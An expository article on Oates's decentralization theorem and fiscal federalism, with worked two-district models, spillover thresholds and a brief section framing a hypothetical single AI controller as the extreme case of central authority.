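# The decentralization theorem: local preferences, cross-border spillovers and the case of a single AI controller

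## The choice between one authority and many

The decentralization theorem is a result in public economics about when local governments serve people better than a central government. The American economist Wallace Oates published it in 1972 in *Fiscal Federalism*, the first comprehensive economic theory of government with several levels. Roughly, the theorem states that local governments do at least as well as a central government that sets the same policy everywhere, if one place's policy does not affect another and the central government cannot do the job more cheaply. Much public policy does not meet both conditions, and most later research is about those cases.

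Drinking water comes close to meeting the condition that one town's choice does not affect its neighbours. When a town filters its water more thoroughly, its own residents drink the water and pay for the filtering, and the next town is no better or worse off. Smoke from a power plant fails the condition, because the host town gets the jobs while the wind carries much of the sulphur over the border to people who cannot vote there. A council that looks after its own voters will accept more smoke than it would if it also had to answer to everyone downwind.

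Each of these towns is a jurisdiction, a territory with its own authority over some policy. States and countries are jurisdictions too. Clean water is a local public good, a service that everyone in one jurisdiction shares. The smoke is a spillover, a benefit or harm that one jurisdiction's policy causes in another. A government internalizes a spillover when it takes it into account in choosing its policy.

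Jurisdictions also differ in the level or kind of public good they want, and the extent of that difference is called preference diversity. It can come from differences in taste or in cost. In 2000 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced a rule that cut the arsenic allowed in drinking water by 80 percent in every district in the country. *Environmental Federalism*, by Oates, reports that complying would cost under $1 per household a year in New York City but more than $300 in very small, mostly rural districts. The EPA expected the rule to prevent 20 to 30 deaths a year nationwide, but the estimate was so uncertain that Oates thought the true figure might be zero. The rule was an example of uniform provision, in which every jurisdiction gets the same level of a public good. Under tailored provision, a central authority chooses different levels for different places, which could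 have spared the small districts this expense.

Arsenic was not the only such case. *Federalism and Environmental Protection* (Dinan and Tawil, 1997), a study for the US Congressional Budget Office, estimated that a proposed limit on certain radioactive contaminants in drinking water would leave households worse off by $38 to $774 a year, even after counting the health benefits. In the smallest water systems, the limit would cost $480 million for each case of cancer it prevented.

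Both sets of figures reflect scale economies, since the cost per household of treating water falls steeply as the number of households rises. Scale economies are usually cited as a reason to centralize, and sometimes that is right. A national laboratory can find out once what a contaminant does to the body and share the answer with fifty states at almost no extra cost, which is why Dinan and Tawil favour federal research on problems that many states share. But a village's treatment plant stays small whoever sets the standard. Its cost per household therefore remains higher than the city's, which strengthens the case for letting the standard differ.

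### How the question arose

The problem goes back to a 1954 paper by Paul Samuelson, which defined a public good as one that people consume in common, so that one person's use subtracts nothing from anyone else's. A streetlight serves the whole street, so its value is the sum of what all the neighbours would pay for it. If three households would pay $50, $30 and $20, and the light costs $80, it is worth installing. But somebody has to find out those amounts, and a household that expects to pay according to its answer does best to give a low one and enjoy the light anyway. Samuelson concluded that no decentralized system of prices could settle on the right amount of such goods.

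Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, accepted this for federal spending but denied it for much of what towns provide, because households can choose among towns but have no such choice over an army. In his model, each town has a more or less fixed package of schools, parks, policing and taxes. A household reveals what it wants by moving to the town it likes best, since it can get that town's package only by living there and paying for it. The more towns there are, and the more they differ, the closer each household comes to its ideal.

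To get this result cleanly, Tiebout assumed that people move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from, and live on dividends and so need not live near a job. He also assumed that every town has a size at which its services cost least per head, that towns below that size recruit residents and towns above it try to lose them, and that no town's services affect any other town. He then relaxed the last assumption, so his paper already contains both sides of the later trade-off between local preferences and spillovers. He observed that a town gains when its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease and suffers when its neighbour polices badly. Where such effects are large enough, he thought "some form of integration may be indicated", and he gave the state police and the FBI as examples.

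*Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024), a survey of the field, traces the line from Samuelson through Tiebout to Oates, who took up the idea that local provision can respond to differences in what people want. Unlike Tiebout's comparison, Oates's does not depend on people moving, only on people in different places wanting different things, for whatever reason, and their local governments responding.

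### Whether people sort themselves

Moving still matters, because it affects how much local choice can gain. Rhode and Strumpf (2001), in *Assessing the Importance of Tiebout Sorting*, include a simple case that makes this exact. Let each resident's loss be the square of the gap between the policy they want and the policy they get. A community that minimizes its residents' total loss then chooses the average of their ideal policies, and the loss per head is

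Σ (share of residents of type *t*) × (ideal policy of type *t* − average ideal)²

which is the variance of what the residents want. If half of them want two police patrols a night and half want six, the community settles on four, and the loss is 4 per head. If they separate into two towns the loss is zero. If half want none and half want eight, the common policy costs 16 per head: twice the disagreement, four times the loss.

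Under one national policy, the loss equals the full variance in people's preferences, wherever they live. Local choice can remove only the part of that loss that comes from differences between towns. If every town had the same mix of residents, every town would choose the same average policy, and local choice would bring no benefit, however much people disagreed.

Rhode and Strumpf tested whether people sort themselves into towns by the public services they prefer. They reasoned that if people choose towns mainly for their services, cheaper moving should make towns less alike. Moving became far cheaper in the United States between 1850 and 1990, but communities became more alike. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of local education spending per head across counties fell from 0.66 in 1890 to 0.25 in 1992. Differences between counties in presidential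 voting also narrowed. In a national housing survey that began in 1973, only 5 percent of recent movers gave public services, including schools, as their main reason for moving, while about half gave work, family or friends.

A series that long also reflects changes in what local governments do. Rhode and Strumpf avoided this problem with an added check across 65 metropolitan areas in 1980 and 1990. Areas with higher commuting costs had greater differences between municipalities, again the reverse of what sorting predicts. But Bayer and McMillan (2012), in *Tiebout Sorting and Neighborhood Stratification*, found in simulations based on estimates of household preferences that lower commuting costs markedly increased segregation by race and education. The two findings may both be right, because Bayer and McMillan's households choose neighbourhoods, and Rhode and Strumpf found that most present-day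 segregation is between neighbourhoods of the same municipality, which receive roughly the same public services.

In *Do People Vote with Their Feet?*, Banzhaf and Walsh (2008) tested whether people move in response to local pollution. They divided urban California into 25,166 circles, each half a mile across, and compared population changes from 1990 to 2000 in circles with and without toxic emissions from nearby industrial sites. Circles with emissions at the start lost 10 to 16 percent of their population relative to the others, and circles where the emissions ended gained 5 to 7 percent. When they gave populous circles more weight, the loss shrank to roughly 3 to 5 percent and the gain to roughly 3 percent.

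So people do move away from dirty air, but that does not show that they are choosing a government. The stricter comparisons are between circles in the same school district or postal code, so many of the people who moved may have kept the same mayor. There is also a theoretical problem. Agrawal and colleagues report that models in which people move freely and then vote on local services can produce mixed communities of the wrong size. Boadway and Tremblay (2010) judged Tiebout's model "far from compelling", either as a description of federations or as a guide to designing them.

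None of this defeats the case for local choice, which can rest on differences unrelated to people moving, such as the cost of clean water in a village. But if American communities have grown as alike as Rhode and Strumpf's figures suggest, a uniform policy now wastes less than it would have in 1890, so the gain from local choice is smaller.

### One function at a time

Functions are usually divided between central and local governments rather than all given to one level. *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* (Oates, 2002) considers which level should handle each function. Stabilising the economy falls mostly to the central government, because when a town cuts taxes in a slump, most of the new spending goes elsewhere. The central government should also provide much of the help for poor households, since a generous town may attract the poor and drive off the rich. Local governments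 should provide services whose benefits stay local. Oates's rule of thumb is to assign each function to the lowest level of government whose territory includes both the benefits and the costs.

Governments follow this rule unevenly. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 led to uniform national standards for air quality, but two years later the Clean Water Act left standards for water quality to the states. Oates could see no clear reason for the difference. Countries also vary widely in how they divide responsibilities between national and lower levels of government. Agrawal and colleagues report that governments below the national level collected 55 percent of tax revenue in Canada and 47 percent in the United States in 2019, compared with an average of 20 percent across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2016–2019.

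The centre can sometimes deal with a spillover by leaving the decision with the town and paying part of the bill, covering a larger share where outsiders gain more. It can also be hard to tell whether a function has spillovers. Dinan and Tawil point out that even drinking water may have a spillover of a sort, if people elsewhere in the country care that everyone's water is safe. A town has no incentive to count that concern when it sets its own standard.

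In principle, a central government could account for every spillover and also fit its policy to each place, which economists call the first best. Oates thought this unlikely for two reasons. A central agency has trouble learning what people want in each locality. Even if it knew, political pressure for equal treatment would make it hard to provide more in one area than in another. These observations are about human governments and their voters, and they may not hold for a different kind of authority.

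### A single AI controller

Advanced AI raises the possibility of such an authority. A single AI controller is one AI system, or one group acting through it, with final authority over all jurisdictions. None exists today. If one did, it would have no neighbours to pollute or to undercut with lower taxes, because every spillover would fall within its own territory. It could take these spillovers into account, but it might not. Local authorities would no longer be independent. Town councils might survive, but only for as long as the controller allowed, and it could overrule them even on their own drinking water. The controller is therefore the extreme case of the centre in Oates's comparison, and how well it would serve people depends heavily on whether it would treat different places differently.

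None of the evidence comes from observing a controller at work. Mathematical models show what follows from given assumptions, such as the assumption that a centre must treat everyone alike. Small changes in those assumptions can reverse the result, and the models do not show how large the losses are in a real case. Simulations can estimate those losses. *Heterogeneous Harm vs. Spatial Spillovers*, by Banzhaf and Chupp, compares central and state policies for American air pollution, but its results are only as good as its estimates of damage and of the cost of cleaning up. Field studies record what governments did, such as how much pollution they let into a river just upstream of a border, but researchers rarely see the same river under both one authority and several. Experiments with AI agents come nearest to testing the kind of system that might make up a controller, but they take place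 in small artificial settings, and managing a simulated resource well does not show that an agent could govern a country.

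## The theorem and the level of spillovers that overturns it

Oates's result is itself a mathematical model, and a short one. Ponce-Rodríguez, Hankla and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Political Economy of Decentralization*, reproduce the original wording of 1972, which depends on four conditions:

- No jurisdiction's supply of the public good affects people in another jurisdiction.
- A central government cannot supply the good more cheaply than local governments can.
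- Each local government supplies the efficient level for its own residents, the level at which the last unit is worth to them together exactly what it costs.
- The central government supplies one level everywhere.

When all four hold, total welfare under local supply is at least as high as under any uniform level, and usually higher.

### Why local choice cannot do worse

The proof takes two lines. Let Wᵢ(g) stand for what the residents of jurisdiction i gain from a level g of the good, after paying for it. Let gᵢ* be the level that makes this gain largest, and let ḡ be any level that a central government might set for everybody. Then

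Wᵢ(gᵢ*) ≥ Wᵢ(ḡ) for every jurisdiction i,

and adding up over all jurisdictions gives

Σ Wᵢ(gᵢ*) ≥ Σ Wᵢ(ḡ).

A town that is free to choose can always pick the level the centre would have set, and it will pick a different one only if that suits it better. The two totals are equal only if the uniform level is best for every jurisdiction.

The argument depends on each condition. With spillovers, one town's gain would also depend on its neighbours' levels, and a town that departed from ḡ to suit itself might hurt those neighbours by more than it gained. If the centre could provide the good more cheaply, a town would have to pay more than the centre for the same level. A council that answers to a few landowners may not choose gᵢ*, in which case the first line fails.

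Oates avoided that last problem by assuming that governments are benevolent. Ponce-Rodríguez and colleagues instead model elections and parties. Local elections make councils answer to residents, and national party leaders who control local nominations give candidates a reason to consider effects beyond their town. Where a country has both, local supply can be better than central supply even with spillovers. Their data on education and health services in 135 countries over 30 years fit this prediction, though countries with strong national parties may differ from others in ways the data do not capture.

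The most important condition is the uniform centre, meaning that the central government must provide the same level in every town. Because of this restriction, it does worse than local governments even if it is well run and knows exactly what every town wants. Without the restriction, the copying argument works equally well in the other direction. A centre that can set a different level in each town can always set the levels that the towns would have chosen, so it cannot do worse than they do, and with spillovers it can do better.

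Oates made uniformity part of the definition of central government. According to Breton's *An Introduction to Decentralization Failure*, Oates reasoned that a central government that supplied what each local government would have supplied would in effect be a federal system, with a separate decision for each jurisdiction. Breton finds this argument unconvincing, as arguments that settle a question by definition usually are. Models that let the centre treat places differently start from the same objection.

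### How large the local gain can be

The proof gives the direction of the difference and leaves its size open. Oates later named three things that determine the size: how much demand varies between jurisdictions, how much costs vary, and how strongly demand responds to price. The effect of price is the least obvious of these. Shani and Reingewertz, in *On the optimal allocation of responsibilities among national and subnational governments*, rework a calculation from Oates's book that shows how it operates. If a resident's demand curve is a straight line, the loss from getting the wrong amount is

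loss = (amount wanted − amount supplied)² / 2b,

where b is the number of units by which the amount wanted falls when the price rises by $1.

If someone wants six police patrols a night and gets four, the loss depends on how strongly their demand responds to price. If a $1 rise in the price of a patrol would make them want half a patrol fewer, b is 0.5 and the loss is $4. If the same rise would make them want only a tenth of a patrol fewer, the loss is $20. A uniform policy hurts people whose demand barely responds to price the most, because the missing patrols are worth far more to them than the patrols cost. The squared term also appeared in Rhode and Strumpf's simple case of residents with different ideal policies, but here it is converted into dollars.

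### A model with two districts

When a good has spillovers, the theorem no longer settles whether to decentralize, and the gain from local fit must be weighed against the harm councils do by ignoring their neighbours. The economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate restated Oates's comparison in a model simple enough to solve by hand, and Agrawal and colleagues use their work to explain when the benefits of decentralization outweigh its drawbacks.

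Two districts have equal populations, and every resident has the same income, y. Each district has its own local public good, say parks, which cost each resident p per unit in tax. A resident's utility, the measure of how well off that person is, is

(1 − m) ln x + m [(1 − κ) ln g(own) + κ ln g(other)].

Here x is the money left for private spending after tax, and g is the amount of parks in each district. The weight m, between 0 and 1, is how much the average resident of the district values parks. The strength of spillovers, κ, runs from 0, where people care only about the parks in their own district, to ½, where they care equally about the parks in both. The natural logarithm, ln, means that a 10 percent increase in parks is always worth the same, so one more park matters more where there are few.

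The same algebra used for parks also applies to harmful spillovers such as smoke. In that case, g is the amount of pollution control, and people downwind benefit from a neighbour's spending.

Consider first what happens when each district decides for itself. A council that looks after its own residents will spend on parks until the last dollar does them as much good there as it would have done in their pockets:

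(1 − m) / (y − pg) = m(1 − κ) / (pg).

Solving for g gives the local level,

g(local) = m(1 − κ)y / ((1 − mκ)p).

Without spillovers this is my/p, so the district spends the share m of its income on parks. The level falls as κ rises, because more of the benefit of each park goes to visitors from next door, who neither vote for the council nor pay its taxes, and more of the residents' own enjoyment comes from parks that their council does not control. A district with an m of 0.2 spends 20 percent of its income on parks when κ is 0 and 11 percent when κ is ½, even though its residents like parks just as much in both cases.

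A central government that must supply the same amount to both districts, and that wants the highest total welfare, chooses

g(uniform) = (m₁ + m₂)y / 2p.

This is the average of what the two councils would choose if there were no spillovers. It does not depend on κ because, when both districts have equally good parks, residents are equally well off however their enjoyment is divided between the two districts' parks.

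As spillovers grow stronger, welfare under the uniform centre stays the same and welfare under local choice falls. The two can cross only once, at the critical spillover level, above which uniform central provision beats local choice. If the two districts want the same amount of parks, that level is zero, because the centre gives both what they want and even a slight spillover makes local choice worse than central provision.

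### A worked example

Set income and the price of parks both to 1, so that every quantity is a share of income. Let m be 0.1 in a low-demand district and 0.3 in a high-demand one. With no spillovers the councils supply 0.1 and 0.3, and total welfare, one average resident from each district, is

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ −0.936.

The uniform centre supplies 0.2 to both, and the total is

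1.6 ln 0.8 + 0.4 ln 0.2 ≈ −1.001.

Both totals are negative because the logarithm of any number below 1 is negative, and only the difference between them, about 0.065, has a meaning. To express that difference in money, suppose that everyone under the uniform policy received a rise in income of some share s. Private spending and parks would both grow by that share, which would add ln(1 + s) to welfare in each district. To close the gap, 2 ln(1 + s) has to equal 0.065, so local choice is worth about 3.3 percent of income in this example. Under the uniform policy, the low-demand district bears a loss equivalent to about 3.7 percent of its income because it pays for more parks than it wants, and the high-demand district bears a loss of about 2.9 percent because it has too few.

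The table below repeats the calculation for stronger spillovers. Total welfare under the uniform centre is −1.001 in every row. The last column gives the rise in income that people under the worse arrangement would need to be as well off as people under the better one.

| Spillover strength κ | Parks, low-demand district | Parks, high-demand district | Total welfare, local choice | Better arrangement and its lead |
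|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.300 | −0.936 | Local, 3.3% of income |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.278 | −0.960 | Local, 2.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.082 | 0.255 | −0.989 | Local, 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.231 | −1.024 | Uniform, 1.1% |
| 0.4 | 0.063 | 0.205 | −1.066 | Uniform, 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.176 | −1.120 | Uniform, 6.2% |

Centralization does better than decentralization once κ exceeds about 0.24, when residents put slightly less than a quarter of their concern for parks on those in the neighboring district. Centralizing a good with no spillovers costs 3.3 percent of income here, and leaving a good with the strongest possible spillovers to the districts costs nearly twice that.

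Free-riding, where each council leaves the work to the other, explains only a small part of the decline in this example. If the two councils had kept supplying 0.1 and 0.3 as κ rose from 0 to 0.2, total welfare would still have fallen from −0.936 to −0.980. The cuts they actually make lower it only a little further, to −0.989. Most of the loss arises because people in the high-demand district now depend partly on their neighbour's few parks. People in the low-demand district gain from the larger parks across the border, but they care less about parks, so their gain does not make up for the loss. The low-demand council ought to build more, but it has no reason to.

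Preference diversity therefore gives local choice its initial lead but also makes that lead shrink faster as spillovers grow. Halving the difference in tastes, so that the districts have an m of 0.15 and 0.25, cuts the initial lead to about a quarter, from 3.3 percent of income to 0.8 percent. The critical spillover level drops much less, from about 0.24 to about 0.18. A planner who knew only that two districts had similar tastes could safely conclude that a uniform policy would do little harm, but would still need to know the strength of the spillover to tell which arrangement was better.

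None of these percentages describes a real service, and the model assumes that people don't move. Bloch and Zenginobuz (2015), in *Oates' Decentralization theorem with Imperfect Household Mobility*, let households move in response to taxes and found that easier movement favours centralization, nearly the opposite of what a reader of Tiebout would expect. Jurisdictions that compete for residents supply less of the public good, which makes local choice worse. Mobility also improves centralization when the majority favours its own district, because people in the neglected district can move there.

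### When the centre is cheaper

The theorem's remaining condition is that the centre has no cost advantage. If running one parks department instead of two saved more than 3.3 percent of income, central provision would be better than local provision in the first example even without spillovers. That is a large saving on a service that takes a fifth of income, and the centre would have to supply parks about 15 percent more cheaply per unit to achieve it.

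Much smaller savings are enough once something else has reduced the local lead. With a κ of 0.2, the centre needs to be only 3 percent cheaper. With the more similar tastes of 0.15 and 0.25 and no spillovers, it needs to be about 4 percent cheaper. A moderate spillover and a modest saving can therefore justify centralizing together when neither would be enough alone.

A saving counts in the centre's favour only if towns cannot get it any other way. Shani and Reingewertz point out that small governments can buy jointly or hire an outside contractor. Ten villages that share a contract for refuse trucks may pay what a city pays, and each can still decide how often the trucks come. The villages gain scale in production and keep the decision about the level of service, which is what the theorem is about.

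Some costs are harder to share in this way. Every independent country needs a legal system, a foreign ministry and usually an army, and their cost does not grow in proportion to the population. Spolaore (2012), in *The Economics of Political Borders*, uses this fact to explain the size of countries. If scale economies were all that mattered, a single world government would be the most efficient arrangement. But a larger population usually has more varied preferences and still has to share one legal system and one foreign policy.

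Spolaore illustrates the trade-off with three regions of equal population: North, Centre and South. Suppose a separate government has a fixed cost of $900 per person in each region. A union needs only one government, at $300 per person, so it saves everyone $600. The union adopts the type of government the Centre prefers, since a majority will accept that compromise. Suppose people in the North and South would value a government of their own choosing $700 more. The union then leaves people in the Centre $600 better off and everyone else $100 worse off. The total gain exceeds the total loss, but two-thirds of voters would choose to leave the union.

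The union in this example is efficient as long as the mismatch costs each person in the North and South less than $900, but those regions will support it only if the cost is below $600. Between those two figures, payments from the Centre could win their support. If each person in the Centre gave up $467, each person in the other two regions could receive about $233, and everyone would be $133 better off. Spolaore doubts that the North and South would believe a promise of such payments, because the Centre could stop paying once the union existed and leaving had become harder.

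Alberto Alesina and Spolaore had found the same tendency with a more general model in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997). Voters create more countries than is efficient unless there is a suitable system of transfers. They also found that closer economic integration increases the number of countries. A small country that can sell to the whole world does not need a large home market, so it gives up less by being small. The growth of the United Nations from 51 member states in 1946 to 193 in 2012 fits this account, although the end of colonial empires would have produced many new states anyway.

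Rulers who do not depend on voters make the opposite mistake. In Spolaore's example, a ruler who could keep everything that people earned beyond the cost of government would save two sets of fixed costs by uniting the three regions, and would not suffer from the mismatch. The size of existing countries is therefore poor evidence about the best size, since neither voters nor autocrats reliably choose it.

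There is better direct evidence on economies of scale than on differences in what people want from government. Spolaore reports that government spending is a larger share of the economy in countries with fewer people, as one would expect if many costs are fixed. Research on Japanese municipalities found large economies of scale in local services, and more municipalities than would be efficient. Researchers have mostly had to measure differences in preferences with proxies such as ethnic and linguistic diversity, which Spolaore considers imperfect. Comparing large countries with small ones does not help much either. Where people disagree strongly, they may already have split into small countries, so today's small countries are not necessarily more harmonious than large ones.

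### When stronger spillovers favour local choice

In the two-district model, every increase in spillovers helps the centre. Koethenbuerger (2007), in *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”*, showed that this is not a general rule. In Koethenbuerger's model there are again two regions with different tastes, and a resident of one region enjoys

g(own) + α g(other),

which is the whole of the home region's supply plus a fraction α of the neighbour's. The difference from the earlier model is small but important. There, a larger κ moved a fixed amount of concern from one district's parks to the other's. Here, a larger α makes everyone better off, and by more if the neighbour supplies more.

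It follows that a small increase in α favours whichever arrangement supplies more in total. For each unit of increase in α, the centre's welfare minus local welfare changes by

[2g(uniform) − g(high) − g(low)] / (1 + α).

When spillovers are weak, two regions that decide for themselves may together supply more than the centre would, even though each council ignores the benefit to its neighbours. The ignored benefit is then small, and the high-demand region may supply so much that the total exceeds twice the uniform level. For this to happen, the value of an extra unit must fall fairly slowly as supply grows. In Koethenbuerger's terms, the elasticity of that value, η, must be below 1, so that a 10 percent increase in supply reduces the value of a further unit by less than 10 percent. In the two-district model η is exactly 1, which is one reason the effect never appears there.

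Suppose a unit of the good costs $1 and an amount G is worth 2θ√G dollars to the people of a region, where θ measures how much they want it, so that η is ½. Koethenbuerger illustrates the result with a θ of 2 in one region and 7 in the other. With no spillovers, the regions supply 4 and 49 units, or 53 in total. The uniform centre uses the average θ of 4.5 and supplies 20.25 units to each region, or 40.5 in total. Local choice produces $12.50 more in value net of cost. If α rises to 0.05, this advantage grows to about $13, because the low-demand region now benefits from a twentieth of its neighbour's large supply.

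The effect is limited in this example. Once α reaches about 0.08, the low-demand region gets all it wants from its neighbour's supply and stops supplying anything itself. Koethenbuerger's analysis covers only cases in which both regions contribute.

More importantly, the effect occurs only where local choice is already better than central control. Koethenbuerger proved that in this model, as spillovers rise, the better arrangement can switch from local choice to central control but never back. There is therefore still at most one critical spillover level, and Oates's general conclusion holds. Koethenbuerger expects that it might not hold in models where local governments have other faults, or the centre has other advantages, besides those that come from spillovers. The better arrangement might then switch more than once.

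This difference affects how one reads evidence. Suppose a new study finds that a larger share of a city's museum spending benefits visitors than previously thought. In the two-district model, that would always count in favour of a national museum service. In Koethenbuerger's model, it might count in favour of leaving museums to the city, if the city spends heavily on them and a national service would lower its spending to a common level.

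### A tier between town and nation

So far the choice has been between the smallest unit of government and a single authority over everyone, but most countries also have a level in between. Shani and Reingewertz cite an OECD survey in which 72 percent of 135 countries had at least two levels of government below the national one. Their model therefore has three tiers: towns, regions made up of several towns, and a central government.

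Each resident wants a certain number of units of a service. Units up to that number are worth V each, any beyond it are worth nothing, and every unit costs C, which residents pay whether they want it or not. If a government supplies the average number that its residents want, Q, the surplus per resident is

Q(V − C) − ½VD,

where D is the average distance between what a resident wants and that average. Moving the service up a tier usually raises D, because a region contains more variety than a town. It may also lower C, and the move pays if the saving is the larger of the two. If residents want ten units on average, each worth $30, and the move raises D from 2 units to 3, the extra mismatch costs $15 per resident. The region would have to supply each unit at least $1.50 more cheaply to justify the change. The same sum can then be done again for the step from region to nation.

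Spillovers enter the model when people cross a border to use a better service. A family may enrol a child in the next town's high school for its advanced science classes, and that town bears the cost. A regional government that covers both towns considers both the pupils who cross and the taxpayers who pay for them, so the problem does not have to go to the national government. Shani and Reingewertz conclude that a service should move up one tier when residents of the two towns want similar things and many cross the border. When the towns want very different things, each should keep its own service however many people cross.

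That second conclusion is stronger than the model can support. Its towns always supply the average amount their residents want. Unlike the councils in the two-district model, they never cut back when outsiders benefit, so the model leaves out one of the main harms that a higher tier is supposed to prevent. The average is also not generally the best level for a town. With these preferences, a government maximizing its residents' surplus would keep adding units until the share of residents who still wanted more fell to C/V. If a unit costs a third of what it is worth, the government would stop when a third of residents still wanted more, usually at a level above the average.

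The case for a middle tier does not depend on these details, and the two-district example can show it. Suppose the country has a second pair of districts, far from the first, with m equal to 0.3 in one and 0.5 in the other. People visit parks in both districts of their own pair but never travel further. If spillovers within each pair are strong, each pair benefits from a common authority, which would supply 0.2 to both districts in the first pair and 0.4 to both in the second. A national government limited to one level would supply 0.3 to all four. That would cost a further 2.4 percent of income without addressing any spillover that the two regional authorities had not already addressed.

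The two regional authorities fit Oates's rule of thumb, since each is the lowest level that contains all the effects. A river basin authority can likewise contain the effects of sewage that flows from one town to the next. Carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere, so only a global authority would include everyone the gas affects.

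## Models in which the centre can treat places differently

Oates's case for local choice assumes that the centre must treat every place alike. Lockwood (2005) calls this assumption "ad hoc" in *Fiscal Decentralization*, a survey of the field. Economists needed it because a benevolent centre that could treat places differently would never do worse than local governments. But a government that builds parks in two districts can usually build more in one than in the other.

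### The two districts under a tailoring centre

The two-district example shows how much tailoring is worth. As before, every amount is a share of income, and the weight that residents put on parks is 0.1 in the low-demand district and 0.3 in the high-demand one. A centre that wants the highest total welfare counts everyone who uses a park, wherever they live. In the low-demand district it therefore supplies

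0.1(1 − κ) + 0.3κ,

and in the high-demand district

0.3(1 − κ) + 0.1κ.

When κ is 0.2, these are 0.14 and 0.26, whereas the councils would choose 0.082 and 0.255. Nearly all the extra parks therefore go to the low-demand district, whose council had ignored its neighbours' strong demand.

How well this works depends on who pays. The table shows total welfare when everyone pays the same tax and when the centre also sets a separate tax for each district.

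| Spillover strength κ | Local choice | Uniform provision | Tailored parks, equal tax | Tailored parks and taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.936 | −1.001 | −0.948 | −0.936 |
| 0.1 | −0.960 | −1.001 | −0.968 | −0.955 |
| 0.2 | −0.989 | −1.001 | −0.983 | −0.970 |
| 0.237 | −1.001 | −1.001 | −0.987 | −0.974 |
| 0.5 | −1.120 | −1.001 | −1.001 | −0.988 |

With an equal tax and no spillovers, the tailoring centre does worse than the councils by about 0.6 percent of income. It builds the right parks, but people in the low-demand district pay 0.2 for parks that cost 0.1. It does better than local choice once κ passes about 0.16. At κ = 0.237, where local choice and uniform provision tie, it is better than either by 0.7 percent of income. At the strongest possible spillover, everyone cares equally about both districts' parks, so the best plan is uniform and tailoring gains nothing.

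If the centre can also set taxes separately, it charges 0.1 in the low-demand district and 0.3 in the high-demand one. It then matches local choice when there are no spillovers and beats it when there are any. With κ at 0.2, people in the high-demand district pay 0.3, of which 0.26 goes on their own parks and 0.04 on parks next door. This is the first best, so local choice cannot do better however much preferences differ.

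### How uniform central governments are

Oates doubted that a real centre would tailor its policies to each place, because it would know too little about local conditions and face pressure to treat places equally. Evidence about how governments behave could confirm or refute both claims.

Breton refused to treat central policy as uniform by definition, and gives examples of central governments treating places differently. Canada's federal government pursues different objectives for its Atlantic and Pacific fisheries. In France, the central government designs a policy and lets a prefect, its official in the area, adapt it to local conditions. National governments clear snow only where it falls. Breton also warns against reading too much into the uniformity that does exist, since citizens may want everyone to have the same right to a passport, for example.

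Spending also departs from the assumption of uniformity. Lockwood's survey cites Knight's study of projects that the US Congress singles out for funding in its annual spending bills. Small states, which have more seats per head, receive significantly more of this money per head. This is not the kind of tailoring that raises welfare, because the amount a state receives depends on its seats in Congress rather than on what its residents want.

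Central governments also know more about local areas than Oates's argument assumes. In Britain, Lockwood reports, the centre financed about 60 percent of local government spending, mainly through a grant based on a formula that used demographic, social and economic data about each area. In theory, a benevolent centre could also get districts to reveal what they want, for example by offering each one a menu of service levels at different prices, so that a district that exaggerated its needs would have to pay for the extra service.

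Even inexact tailoring can be useful. If the loss grows with the square of the gap between what people want and what they get, a centre that moves halfway from the uniform level to each district's ideal removes three-quarters of the loss. To defend local choice where there are spillovers, one would therefore have to show that central governments hardly tailor at all, or tailor in the wrong direction. Lockwood thinks the wrong direction is more likely, since national legislators answer mainly to voters in their own regions.

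### A legislature instead of a planner

Besley and Coate (1999), in *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods*, built this problem into the two-district model by replacing the well-meaning planner with a legislature. Each district elects one representative. One of the two, chosen at random, sets the amount of parks in both districts, and everyone pays the same tax.

In using this power, the representative gives weight μ, which runs from ½ to 1, to their own welfare and 1 − μ to that of the other district's representative. At ½ the legislature is fully cooperative and both count equally. At 1 the ruling district ignores the other. The cooperative extreme corresponds to the theory in political science that legislators follow a norm of reciprocity and share benefits widely, and the other extreme corresponds to the theory that the smallest coalition able to pass a bill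 takes everything.

Suppose μ is 1 and κ is 0.2. If the low-demand district holds power, it supplies 0.16 at home and 0.04 next door; if the high-demand district does, it supplies 0.48 at home and 0.12 next door. Each ruling district spends the share of income its own residents would like and puts four-fifths of the money into its own parks. Averaged over the two outcomes, people would need about 9 percent more income to be as well off as under local choice. Under Oates's uniform centre, they would need less than 1 percent more.

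A cooperative legislature avoids this lottery, but voters can exploit it. Suppose two identical districts have no spillovers and their residents put a weight of 0.2 on parks. Each district pays only half the cost of its own parks and its neighbour's taxes cover the rest, so its voters gain by electing someone who values parks more than they do. In equilibrium, both districts elect a representative with a weight of one-third, and the country spends a third of its income on parks although everyone wanted to spend a fifth. The resulting loss is equivalent to 4.5 percent of income.

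In the main example, with weights of 0.1 and 0.3, voters also choose representatives who want more parks than they do as long as spillovers are weak. Once κ passes about 0.18, the low-demand district elects someone who wants no parks at all, and the high-demand district elects someone with a weight of 0.6. This happens because both districts now care about parks on either side of the border, so they disagree mainly about the total. With κ at 0.2, this cooperative legislature supplies 0.12 and 0.48, the same amounts the high-demand district would impose if it ruled alone.

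Working out when each kind of centre overtakes local choice in this example gives the following critical spillover levels.

| Kind of centre | Critical spillover level |
|---|---|
| Planner who tailors parks and taxes | 0 |
| Planner who tailors parks, equal tax | 0.16 |
| Planner limited to uniform provision | 0.24 |
| Cooperative legislature (μ = ½) | 0.37 |
| Legislature where one district rules (μ = 1) | 0.42 |

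How the centre makes decisions therefore matters more here than whether it can tailor policy to each place. Lifting the uniformity rule lowers the critical level by 0.08 if a planner is in charge and taxes stay equal. Replacing the uniform planner with a legislature that is free to tailor policy raises it by 0.13 or more.

Besley and Coate found that, in general, local choice is better when spillovers are weak, and that the critical level of spillovers rises as tastes diverge. Oates had concluded the same, but Besley and Coate did not assume uniformity. They also found that local choice can be better even for identical districts, which Oates's comparison rules out when there is any spillover. Strong spillovers help the centre partly because they reduce the conflict inside it, since a ruler whose constituents use the neighbour's parks has a reason to look after those parks.

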